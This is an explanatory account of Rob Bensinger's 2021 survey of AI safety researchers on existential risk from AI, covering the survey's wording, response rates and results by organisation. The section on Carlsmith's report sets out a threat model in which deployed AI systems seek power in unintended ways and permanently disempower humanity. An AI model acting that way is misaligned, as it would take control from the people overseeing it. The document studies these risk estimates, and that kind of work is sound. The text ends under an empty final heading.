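# Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of researchers on existential risk from AI

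## The dispute that led to the survey, 2017 to April 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He asked how likely they thought it was that humanity's future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been, first because people did too little technical research on making AI safe, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, and Bensinger published their answers on 1 June. The survey grew out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The argument was partly about how large the people who studied this risk for a living believed it was, which nobody had checked.

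### The organisations

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that did mathematical research on how to make highly capable AI safe. OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London were companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Both employed safety researchers. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which merged it with another research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large-scale threats to humanity and the governance of AI until it closed in April 2024. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, did technical research under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.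 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave grants to much of the field and employed its own researchers.

### The public estimates

The argument concerned the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Extinction is the clearest example, but people could survive an existential catastrophe. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of humanity becoming permanently trapped in a dystopia by its economic or political systems. This would count even if billions of people were alive, because they could never escape.

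The oldest estimate raised in the argument dates from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that participants' median estimate was 5% for superintelligent AI wiping out humanity before 2100, and 19% for extinction from any cause. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and said its results should be taken with a grain of salt. One limitation was that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

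A larger survey followed in 2017, of people who worked on machine learning in general. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace 2017) reports how 355 of them split their probability between outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", from very good for humanity to very bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome (the example given was extinction) was again 5%, but this time the question had no deadline.

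The same year, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem by Robert Wiblin, which put the risk of a "serious catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Wiblin had talked to people at some of the organisations above, including Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and Jan Leike of DeepMind, but the range was the charity's own judgement rather than a summary of their views. The charity also estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe.

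In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10, though people often quote this as 10% by 2100. He thought the figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum user MichaelA pointed out that Ord never defined "unaligned" exactly, so the estimate may or may not include, say, an obedient AI system in the hands of a tyrant.

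The estimate that started the argument came from Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. On 28 April 2021 Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at roughly 5%. The worry is a form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intended, and gathers power in order to do so. Carlsmith broke the scenario into six steps:

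1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a very large impact (Carlsmith suggested more than a trillion dollars of damage).
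5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied these to get the overall probability. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% each give just under 5%. Carlsmith acknowledged this, reporting that the total ranged from about 0.1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

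### Whether 5% is a cautious number

On 30 April, Bensinger replied under Carlsmith's post that a 5% chance of catastrophe means a 95% chance of no catastrophe, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". To him, the world looked headed for catastrophe unless something surprising happened. He asked what evidence could bring a careful person above 5% or 6% if the present evidence could not. He thought someone who studies a true claim at length should not end up 94% sure that it is false, and he suspected a fault in the method if they did. The next day he wrote, more generally, that a forecast of 5% is as extreme as one of 95%.

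Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human ratings, disagreed. He argued that the claim that something specific will happen is not on a par with the claim that it won't, because most specific things never happen. People building an AI that outmanoeuvres them and permanently takes their power away is one such specific thing, and we take it seriously only because there is an argument for it. Its likelihood therefore depends on how likely the argument is to be right. Christiano thought the argument brittle because it requires several separate things to go wrong. People have to be able to build such a system by the date in question and choose to do so, and the system then has to turn on them even though they had every reason to prevent that.

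I would not read this as a defence of 5% in particular, and neither did Christiano offer it as one.

 

Christiano granted that some of the steps, such as the incentive to build powerful AI, may well be very likely. He also granted that one underlying cause might make several steps happen together, in which case it is better to argue about that cause directly. He thought the median MIRI employee was overconfident on many of these points.

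Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described evidence that we might expect to see if doom were likely, but don't. People might behave much more like the power-seeking agents of the theory, doing far more anti-ageing research and nearly always attaching conditions to inheritances. They might also be much worse at coordinating, so that there would have been a nuclear war some time after 1945, more planes would crash, and unions would never have worked. Carlsmith gave a more general answer, using the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob is right this time, the world will look just as it does now, and it is still correct to bet against him.

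Bensinger suspected that Carlsmith's method committed what people at MIRI call the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can lower a probability by listing more steps and giving each a middling number, especially if they forget how much the earlier steps raise the odds of the later ones, or overlook routes to the same result that skip a step. Carlsmith added an appendix with fewer premises to address this worry, but replied that using a single overall number can make it just as easy to overlook how many things have to be true at once. Another participant, Gregory Lewis, noted that good forecasters of world events often break questions down like this, and that listing separate routes to disaster can make the estimate too high. Whether Carlsmith's method understates the risk depends on how strongly the six steps are correlated and on how much of the risk lies outside them, which Carlsmith put at no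 more than about half.

### What safety researchers believed

Bensinger's more basic complaint was that writers in the effective altruism movement had a record of understating the risk in public. He cited a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of AI with enormous impact within 20 years at "at least 10%" and gave no upper figure, so readers came away with the bottom of the range. He also cited 80,000 Hours' estimate of 1–10%. Bensinger thought he had seen people start out with a figure like 25% or 70%, worry that they would look like crackpots, and then find reasons for a figure under 10%. He admitted it was rude to open a conversation by psychologising, and said he did not know whether any of this applied to Carlsmith.

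Bensinger repeated a prediction he had written in September 2017 to show how far the public figures were from the specialists' own. He had predicted that at least 80% of the people doing safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, CHAI and FHI would see a greater than 10% chance of "a permanent and drastic reduction in the amount of value in our future" because researchers failed to solve one or more technical safety problems. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had excluded the view of most specialists from its range of credible answers without telling its readers. Bensinger thought a careers guide was free to disagree with a field, but should say so and argue its case. He also wrote that the difficulty of forecasting AI did not justify keeping the range under 10%, since uncertainty ought to make a range wider.

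The comparison is a little rougher than Bensinger made it sound. His prediction had no deadline, while 80,000 Hours looked 100 years ahead and Carlsmith only to 2070, so a person could consistently hold 5% by 2070 and well over 10% for all time. But the difference in scope makes the gap larger, because his prediction covered only catastrophes that follow from unsolved technical problems, while the 80,000 Hours range also included lesser disasters. (Bensinger quoted its wording as "severe, even existential catastrophe"; a repost of Wiblin's profile has "serious catastrophe".)

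Bensinger had based his prediction on private correspondence with researchers. Carlsmith, who had consulted a number of specialists for the report, replied that outside MIRI, Bensinger's picture was "in some tension with my own evidence". He wanted more public data, ideally with the probability broken down by cause. But he did not think safety researchers deserved the deference people give to the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, partly because of strong selection in who joins the field.

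Max Daniel had made the argument about selection the day before. Daniel wrote that one can think the risk is lower than safety researchers do without thinking them foolish, because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one. If everyone's estimate is the right figure plus some random error, and those who err upwards join the field, its average will be too high even though its members reason no worse than anyone else. But Daniel added that even the direction of the correction was unclear. Some people may be better at predicting this sort of catastrophe, or quicker to notice warning signs. If the risk is in fact high, they would enter the field early, and their high estimates would be more accurate than the general public's. Bensinger liked the correction, but wrote later in May that a gap as large as he had predicted would still suggest that something was seriously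 wrong with the field.

All this assumed that safety researchers did give high probabilities, which Shah doubted. About six hours after Bensinger repeated the prediction, Shah asked whether he still stood by it and wanted to bet. They would first have to agree on who counted as an AI safety researcher. Shah thought the claim had probably been false in 2017 too, but was less sure of that, and it would be harder to bet on. On 1 May Bensinger replied that they were e-mailing and that he would report back, for instance if they ran a survey to check. He had been considering one for a while. The first invitations went out on 3 May, with an opening question close to the 2017 prediction. On 1 June Shah posted a link to the results in the thread.

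## What the survey asked, whom it reached and how respondents read it

In the survey's two main questions, Bensinger asked how likely respondents thought it was that the "overall value" of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of a particular cause. In Q1 the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in Q2 it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Neither question specified a time frame.

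Bensinger first planned to ask only Q1, which is close to his 2017 prediction, and to ask only technical safety researchers at the five organisations in that prediction. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with FHI, suggested adding something like Q2. Shah suggested including Open Philanthropy, along with people who worked on strategy and forecasting. Bensinger accepted both suggestions. Christiano and Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, also commented on the wording, so two of the people who had disagreed with Bensinger in the forum thread had some say in how he tested his claim. He did not take all the advice he received, and he was sure that each of his advisers would have written a different survey.

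### The world with enough research

Bensinger put three notes under the questions. In Note A, he defined technical AI safety research as good-quality research on how to get highly capable AI systems to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. In Note B, he explained "not doing enough" of this research, since the phrase doesn't specify how much would be enough. He asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar to ours as possible, except that it puts a huge effort into such research.

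To make this concrete, Bensinger suggested imagining whole-brain emulation, a technology that would run a copy of a person's mind on a computer, possibly much faster than a brain runs. Ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, could then work on safety for 200 subjective years, a total of two million researcher-years, and finish well before anyone built AGI. The scenario assumes that the technology would change nothing else about the world. A field of 100 people, which is larger than the organization 80,000 Hours thought the field was in 2017, would need 20,000 years to do as much work.

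Bensinger said that Q1 was not about our future falling short of a perfect one, such as a world where God suddenly hands humanity the best possible program.

The scenario still gave respondents trouble, mainly because it is hard to imagine so much research with everything else held fixed. One wrote that a world making a tremendous effort on technical safety would surely also do far more about governance and ethics, and did not know how to account for this. Another thought that a civilisation willing to stop for a project of this size would also accept slower and less efficient AI for the sake of safety, which alone would remove most of the risk. Strictly speaking, Bensinger had ruled out such changes by saying that nothing else changes. But he had also called the research a "civilizational effort", and it is odd to imagine a civilisation making such an effort while caring no more about the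 problem than ours does. A third respondent imagined alignment research going "much better" than it has, rather than the ideal effort.

The forum user MichaelA, who was not a respondent, ran into the same difficulty. In late May, before releasing the answers, Bensinger posted the questions in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021) so that readers could guess the results. MichaelA at first took Q1 to ask whether a lack of the right research would be the key reason for a bad future, and answered 2.5%. After reading Note B, MichaelA raised the answer to 4% but found the question "a bit weird". MichaelA reasoned that researchers with 200 years to work would notice fairly early that the biggest remaining problems were not technical, and would move on to moral philosophy, political science and AI governance. If someone told them to stick to technical work, they would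 find ways to make the rest look technical. The more problems one lets these imaginary researchers solve, the higher the answer to Q1 becomes.

### Why the two answers can differ

Bensinger explained in Note C that he was asking both questions in case the answers came out very different. Someone might expect misalignment to ruin the future even after the huge research effort, for example, and would then give a lower answer to Q1 than to Q2. The relation is easier to see with three probabilities:

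- *a*: misalignment ruins the future, and the research effort would have prevented it.
- *b*: misalignment ruins the future, and would have done so despite the research.
- *c*: something other than misalignment ruins the future, and the research would have prevented it.

If each ruined future has one main cause, the answer to Q1 is *a* + *c* and the answer to Q2 is *a* + *b*, so Q2 minus Q1 is *b* − *c*.

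Most respondents thought *b* was larger. Of the 43 who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher answer to Q2, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a higher answer to Q1. The medians were 20% for Q1 and 30% for Q2. Q2 answers were higher by as much as 70 percentage points, while Q1 answers were never higher by more than ten.

That widest gap came from a respondent who answered 20% to Q1 and 90% to Q2. If *c* is zero for this person, the research effort would save only two in nine of the futures that misalignment would otherwise ruin. The respondent thought enough technical research was necessary for a good outcome but far from sufficient, because humanity also needs a major effort on a much broader set of things.

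A MIRI researcher who gave 26% and 66% was more specific about what could go wrong. People might solve alignment, but whoever builds the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all. Safe systems might always be less capable than unsafe ones, in which case competition would push people towards the unsafe ones. Or the problem might be impossible to solve, even with two million years of work.

Other respondents shared the worry about builders, but it affected their answers to very different degrees. A strategy researcher at FHI answered 10% and 12%, explaining the small difference by the chance that people building AGI would not follow the research's recommendations. A strategy researcher at Open Philanthropy answered 20% and 50% because work on deployment seemed very important and did not seem to count as technical research.

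Three of the five people who gave Q1 the higher number described losses that research could prevent but that would not count towards Q2. One, who answered 10% to Q1 and 5% to Q2, reasoned that a massive research programme might find technical ways to fix failures of coordination, and so prevent a nuclear war or help people resist authoritarian rule, but was unsure what probability to give this. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, gave some weight to existential risks from AI that have technical solutions but are not about alignment. A MIRI researcher, who answered 98% and 96%, described a case in which the people deploying an AI deliberately use it to save a small fraction of the future's value. This would not count towards Q2 because the AI does what they intended, but nearly all of the future's value is still lost.

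A person who gave two equal answers may still have seen a difference between the questions, since *b* and *c* may cancel out. They may also have given the difference very little thought. One person who answered 10% to both questions wrote that they were not thinking too hard about the difference.

The distinction depends on respondents agreeing about what belongs in Q1, but they disagreed. A researcher at CHAI or elsewhere in UC Berkeley, who answered 68% to Q1 and 63% to Q2, included in Q1 cases where some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it wrongly. The FHI strategy researcher above excluded such cases from Q1, which fully explained the gap between their two answers. An OpenAI researcher answered 15% to Q1, assuming that the ten thousand researchers hand over a blueprint that the people building AGI may or may not follow. If the researchers built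 the AGI themselves, the respondent's Q1 answer would be about the same as their Q2 answer of 30%. Another respondent might have given more than 60% for Q1 if "technical" research included philosophy and social science.

### Who received the survey

Bensinger himself contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He asked representatives of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to pass the survey on to everyone at their organization who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. The survey was open from 3 to 26 May 2021, though some people did not receive it until the 17th. About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied, a response rate of 38%.

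The 117 is approximate because Bensinger depended on other people's counts. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory and thought it might be off by one or two. FHI's representative estimated that the fairly large group they sent the survey to included five to eight people who might not think they qualified or whom Bensinger would not want to include. If none of those people replied, leaving them out raises the response rate only to 39% or 40%. The OpenAI count is less certain. Barnes posted the survey in a Slack channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fitted the description, so the count is her guess at how many members fitted it.

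Respondents could state their affiliation and tick one box if they had done a lot of technical AI safety research, and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis on advanced AI. They interpreted "a lot" differently. An OpenAI researcher left the governance box unticked because they were unsure, while someone who ticked both said they were "grading on a curve" because so little work existed. The person with the 70-point gap didn't know what counted as a lot of safety research and left that box unticked. Nobody listed DeepMind as their affiliation, but seventeen people left the question blank, so people there may still have replied.

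Bensinger found that people who received the survey late were about as likely to answer as those who received it earlier, at least among those who gave an affiliation. The response rate was about 30% for people who received it on 3 or 4 May, 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15 to 17 May, even though some of the last group had only nine days to answer.

This comparison leaves out more than a third of the replies, because Bensinger presumably could not tell when the 17 people without an affiliation had received the survey. It also seems to leave out some recipients, since the 27 people who gave an affiliation are 23% of the 117 recipients, and three groups with rates of 28% to 30% cannot average 23%. Bensinger may not have counted the recipients at DeepMind. Similar rates by date do not show whether the people who replied saw more or less risk than those who did not reply. Bensinger warned that people's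 views might have affected whether they answered.

### How much loss is "drastic"

Bensinger gave no threshold for "drastically less". He had considered writing "existential risk" instead, but worried that people would take it to mean extinction, or the loss of everything the future could hold.

Linch Zhang, who had invited questions about forecasting the pandemic in *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA* (2020), read the phrase several times and was still unsure whether it was relative or absolute. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been is a good one in relative terms, but if the future could contain an astronomical number of good lives, the missing 0.1% is an enormous loss in absolute terms. Bensinger answered that he meant a large relative change, which was why he had written "overall" and called the survey "Existential risk from AI". On the absolute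 reading almost anything would count, because, as he understood it, the expansion of the universe puts hundreds of thousands of stars out of reach for every day that humanity delays settling space.

Zhang then asked how large a relative loss had to be to count as an existential catastrophe. Some people who care about the long-term future would consider getting 90% of its possible value close to a complete success. Bensinger said he would count a 10% loss but not a 0.1% loss, and cited Bostrom's definition, which covers events that "drastically curtail" humanity's potential. Zhang found little help in Bostrom's paper. Bostrom had argued there that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space, and that delays of years or decades matter far less. Zhang took this to mean that a delay of 100 years is not an existential catastrophe.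 By the same ratio, such a delay would lose about 1% × 100 / 10,000,000, or one ten-millionth, of the future's value, so Bostrom's argument shows only that a loss that small does not qualify.

Another reader pointed out that Ord had been clearer. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one where "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Bensinger looked up a later paper by Bostrom and concluded that Bostrom's view was similar. He still preferred his own threshold and found it odd not to count the loss of 40% of the future. But he was now glad he had left his definition out of the survey, since respondents' definitions were probably closer to Ord's.

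Bensinger had left "drastic" vague on purpose, because many of the scenarios that worry people are so extreme that the threshold makes no difference. If an AGI failure almost always destroys 98% or more of the future's value, it does not matter whether "drastic" begins at 50% or 80%. This reasoning works for people who expect failures to be that total, but the survey did not check whether respondents did. Bensinger later agreed that he would probably use a number if he ran the survey again. Zhang also suggested asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost, which would need no threshold.

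Bensinger told Zhang that no respondent had expressed confusion about whether the loss was relative or absolute. That was true, but one respondent had called the phrase confusing for another reason. The phrase could describe a future in which humanity destroys the world, or one far better than the present that could have been better still. This respondent answered 20% to both questions as a sort of compromise, and would have given a lower number if the phrase covered only the first kind of future and a higher one if it covered both.

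### Whose intentions, and compared with what

Respondents had to decide for themselves what Q2 meant by an AI system not doing what people intended. A MIRI researcher who answered 70% thought a lot depended on whether this referred to the deployers' current values or the values they would hold after reflection. An FHI researcher observed that deployers may want terrible things, in which case the future could be better if the AI did not do as they wished. This researcher took Q2 to be about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future in general and answered 56%, but would have answered 38% if taking the question literally.

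The MIRI researcher who answered 96% included cases where deployers do not care what happens. The researcher counted these as misalignment because even careless people expect something other than instant death. Without these cases, the answer would have been about 85%.

The largest shift came from a strategy researcher at FHI who read Q2 broadly and gave 10% to Q1 and 50% to Q2. The best futures may require advanced AI that does what people want. If so, a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI also falls far short, and one could say that this is because no AI did what people wanted, even though misalignment played no part. On the most plausible narrow reading, this respondent's answer to Q2 was more like 15%, which reduces the gap between the two answers from 40 points to five. Anyone else who read Q2 broadly without mentioning it would also have raised the Q2 figures.

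Bensinger also described a comparison world for Q1 but not for Q2. One respondent, who gave Q2 80%, compared the future we should expect with one in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want. They had been unsure whether to compare that second future with one in which humanity makes a serious effort on alignment instead.

Twenty-six people left comments, and many of them warned against reading much into their numbers. The Berkeley researcher who gave 68% and 63% said that a few more hours' thought or a change of mood could move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another respondent had spent about three minutes on their answers. One person entered ranges instead of single numbers, 10–50% for Q1 and 10–90% for Q2, because their estimates kept moving within those ranges. This person thought such estimates were useful for choosing which problem to work on, but not for people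 already trying to solve it. Bensinger noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities were much more likely to comment on the substance of the questions, but he did not know why.

Bensinger also published *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) on LessWrong, a related discussion site, where the high answers made one reader wonder whether some people had given conditional probabilities. They might have answered how likely a ruined future would be *if* AI systems were misaligned, rather than how likely it was that misalignment would ruin the future. Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 10%, and the chance that it would then ruin the future at 90%, should answer 9% to Q2 but would answer 90% on this misreading. A commenter replied that at least one person working on long-term AI risk did give probabilities this high to the questions as asked, but the commenter did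 not know whether that person had taken part.

The comments give some support to the reply. Of the five people who answered 90% or more to Q2, only two left comments. One was the person who gave only 20% to Q1 while believing that enough research was necessary for a good outcome. If so, the chance of a bad outcome without that research is close to 100%, so the 20% cannot be a conditional probability. The other was the MIRI researcher whose 96% would fall to 85% if careless deployers did not count. That drop makes sense only if the answer includes the chance that misalignment happens at all.

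## The answers, and how they differed by organisation

Respondents' answers ranged from 1.9% to 98% on Q1 and from 2% to 98% on Q2. The medians were 20% for Q1 and 30% for Q2, and the means were about 30% and 40%. These figures cover 43 people and exclude the respondent who gave ranges instead of single numbers.

The lowest pair of answers, 1.9% and 2%, came from a technical safety researcher at OpenAI, who still put the chance that humans achieve AGI at about 94%. Two MIRI researchers gave the highest pairs, 98% and 96% from one and 96% and 98% from the other.

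The means are higher than the medians because answers can be further above the median than below it. The median for Q1 is 20%, so an answer can be at most 20 points below it but up to 80 points above. Nine people answered 60% or more to Q1, and their answers make up over half of the sum of all answers. The other 34 people averaged 17%. The mean of 30% is a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed, since only one person answered 30% and only four others were within five points of it.

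One reader was surprised by how widely the answers were spread, and suggested that future surveys ask people for two numbers, one for their "inside view", based on their own reasoning about the problem, and one for their view after considering what other informed people think. The reader expected the second set of numbers to be closer together. Bensinger had not told respondents which kind to give, so some of the spread may come from some people giving the first kind and others the second.

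Bensinger published every pair of answers, without names and in random order, along with a chart. Each point is one person, with Q1 on the horizontal axis and Q2 on the vertical. Colours show the organisation, and shapes show the kind of work: circles for technical safety researchers, squares for strategy researchers, diamonds for people who ticked both boxes and triangles for people who ticked neither. Bensinger left the respondent who gave ranges off the chart. That person was one of two who ticked both boxes, so the chart has a single diamond, in the top right-hand corner. In four places, all at 25% or less on Q1, two or three points lie on top of each other, so the low end is a little more crowded than it looks.

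### MIRI and everyone else

Bensinger posted averages for each organisation in comments, mostly under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. The table adds the medians and ranges from the individual answers.

| Organisation named | People | Q1 median | Q1 mean | Q2 median | Q2 mean | Q2 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
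| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 16% | 42.5% | 35% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 19% | 15% | 27% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 13% | 26% | 21% | 2–30% |
| None | 16 | 20% | 33% | 35% | 45% | 3–95% |
| All | 43 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2–98% |

The table leaves out the respondent who gave ranges, who named no organisation, and it has no row for DeepMind because nobody named it.

On Q2, everyone who named MIRI as their employer gave a higher answer than anyone who named another organisation. The lowest MIRI answer was 66%, and the highest from another organisation was 63%. If answers were unrelated to working at MIRI, the chance that its five respondents would give the five highest answers among the 27 people who named an employer would be about 1 in 80,000. The two groups are less clearly separated on Q1, where one MIRI researcher answered only 26%.

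The 22 people who named another organisation averaged about 19% on Q1 and 28% on Q2. Their medians were 12.5% and 26%. (Bensinger posted 10% for the Q1 median, but the two middle answers are 10% and 15%.)

How much the MIRI answers affect the overall result can be worked out from the group means. The overall mean for Q2 is

(5 × 80 + 22 × 27.8 + 16 × 44.6) / 43 ≈ 40%.

Without the five MIRI answers it is

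(22 × 27.8 + 16 × 44.6) / 38 ≈ 35%.

The median for Q2 stays at 30%. On Q1 the mean falls from 30% to 25%, and the median from 20% to 15%.

This may not remove all of MIRI's influence, since some of the people who named no organisation may have worked there too. Seventeen people at MIRI received the survey, so up to 12 of them could be in that group. Five people in the group gave Q2 more than 63%, higher than anyone who named an organisation other than MIRI. If all five worked at MIRI, the mean for everyone else would be 27%, almost the same as for the 22 people known to work elsewhere. But they may equally have been pessimists from other organisations who preferred not to say where they worked.

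Bensinger worked at MIRI, so he checked whether this had made people there more willing to reply. They were 15% of the recipients and 19% of the people who named an organisation, a difference of about one person. Giving MIRI a 15% weight among those 27 people would lower their mean answer to Q2 from 37% to 35%. The check cannot detect an excess of MIRI staff among people who left the affiliation question blank.

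### Disagreement within organisations

Bensinger thought the organisations' answers differed a fair amount even with MIRI excluded. That is hard to establish from such small groups, particularly as answers often varied more within organisations than between them. The two respondents from CHAI or elsewhere in UC Berkeley answered 15% and 63% to Q2, so their mean of 39% is 24 percentage points from either answer.

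At FHI, half of the ten respondents gave answers close to 10% on both questions. The other half ranged from 10% to 50% on Q1 and from 15% to 56% on Q2. Two of the high Q2 answers, 50% and 56%, depended on how the respondents read the question. Both respondents also gave lower figures for other readings, and using those figures reduces FHI's mean for Q2 from 27% to about 22%, roughly the same as OpenAI's.

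A third person at FHI answered 50% to both questions and described a possible future in which AI systems become cheap and behave much like people with a single obsession, such as mathematics. Governments then run many copies of them as researchers, and science speeds up enormously. This person listed two dangers, that individuals might misuse the AI early on and that later inventions might change human life for the worse. For instance, a drug that makes everyone happy could leave humanity content to live as monks. Neither danger requires a misaligned AI, although the respondent may have had other dangers in mind.

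At Open Philanthropy, two of the four respondents answered 50% to Q2 but no more than 20% to Q1. One of them had left work on deployment out of Q1. The other worried that human preferences might be too incoherent, and too dependent on the order in which people come to hold them, for a reliably good outcome ever to have been possible. An AI could then only shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and satisfy those, leaving people in a world they would have disliked if they had developed slightly differently. This respondent wondered whether that was really a central example of what the question was about. A third respondent, who answered 25% and 35%, had not worked on AI for about four years and called the answer a general impression.

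### Technical and strategy researchers

People who did technical work tended to give higher answers than people who did strategy. The medians were 22.5% on Q1 and 35% on Q2 for the 26 respondents who ticked only the technical box, and 12% and 16.5% for the ten who ticked only the strategy box. Some of the difference is due to four of the technical respondents who named MIRI, which none of the strategy respondents did. Without those four, the technical medians are still higher, at 20% and 30%.

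However, the strategy researchers' median for Q2 is fragile. Six of the ten answered 18% or less, and the other four answered 50% or more. Two more replies of 50% would have doubled the median to 34%. The difference between the two kinds of researcher could easily be due to which strategy researchers happened to reply.

### The 2017 prediction

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would see a greater than 10% risk from unsolved technical problems. He tested this using the survey respondents who named one of the five and ticked at least one of the research boxes. Of these 19 people, 11 (58%) answered Q1 with more than 10%. Of the 15 who did technical research, 10 (67%) gave more than 10%.

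Bensinger accepted that this was well short of 80%. He expected that changes in the field since 2017 explained at least part of the gap. But he also thought the result cast some doubt on his original claim, and that he should have hedged more when he repeated it in 2021. Nobody had asked the same question in 2017, so the survey can't show whether the field had changed or the claim had been wrong all along, as Shah suspected.

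Chance alone could explain the result for technical researchers, but it is a less plausible explanation for the larger group. If exactly 80% of the people in question would give Q1 more than 10%, and Bensinger had drawn his respondents at random, a sample of 15 would contain ten or fewer such people about 16% of the time, and a sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer about 2% of the time. The smaller group is arguably the fairer test, because the prediction was about safety researchers and Bensinger only later decided to survey strategy researchers as well.

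But the test covers only people who chose to reply and to name their employer, so they are not a random sample. It also includes nobody known to work at DeepMind, one of the five organisations in the prediction. Colleagues read the same arguments and talk to each other, so 19 answers carry less information than 19 independent ones would. Bensinger noted that some respondents had probably followed the forum argument, which might have anchored them, and that people might have wanted to please him because he was known to think the risk was high. If these biases raised the answers, the true share was even further below 80%.

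The people who named no organisation answered this question much like those who named one. Of the 12 who ticked only the technical box, eight (again 67%) answered Q1 with more than 10%. Some may have worked outside the five organisations, since the survey also went to Open Philanthropy and to people who had left OpenAI.

The result depends heavily on the words "greater than" in Bensinger's prediction. Of the eight people in the group of 19 who did not pass the threshold, five answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have fitted and he would have been right. People like round numbers, so the difference between 10% and 11% probably means little. The Q2 answers come much closer to the prediction, with 15 of the 19 above 10%, but the prediction was about unsolved technical problems, which Q1 matches more closely.

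Bensinger had complained that 80,000 Hours' range of 1–10% excluded the view of most specialists. Eleven of 19 respondents gave Q1 more than 10%, so the complaint appears correct even though the prediction failed. But that majority depends on MIRI, whose five respondents all gave more than 10%. Only six of the other 14 did.

### What the missing replies could change

Seventy-three of the roughly 117 recipients did not reply, and their views could change the picture a great deal. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 26 (60%) answered 30% or more to Q2. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, set out how far such a share could be from the truth when nothing is known about the people who did not answer. They were writing about election polls, but the same reasoning works here. Let *r* be the share of people who answered and *s* the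 share of those answers that were 30% or more. The share among everyone is then somewhere between

*r* × *s* and *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*).

The share of all recipients who would answer 30% or more to Q2 could be anything from 22% to 85%. Of the 117 recipients, 43 gave a usable answer (*r* = 43/117), and 26 of those answered 30% or more (*s* = 26/43). Of the other 74, 73 did not reply and one gave ranges. The lower end of the range, 26/117, assumes that all 74 would have answered less than 30%, and the upper end, 100/117, assumes that they would all have answered 30% or more.

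The width of this range equals the share of people who did not answer, so sending the survey to more people would not narrow it if the same proportion replied. Someone who has to give a single figure might do better with the middle of the range, 54%, than with the 60% found among respondents. Dominitz and Manski show that the midpoint minimises the largest possible error, which here is 32 percentage points, compared with 38 for the 60% figure.

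The median for the whole group is even less certain, because more than half of the recipients gave no usable answer. It would be 1% if all of those people believed the risk was 1%, and 99% if they all believed it was 99%.

The people who did not reply probably would not all have agreed with each other, and an assumption about how their answers were split gives a narrower range. For example, if between 30% and 80% of them would have put the risk at 30% or more, the share among all recipients is between 41% and 73%. But that range depends on the assumption, and it is not obvious which way the missing answers lean. People may have skipped the survey because they think the risk is too small to bother with, or because they think it is large and feel they have more urgent things to do.

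### What readers had expected

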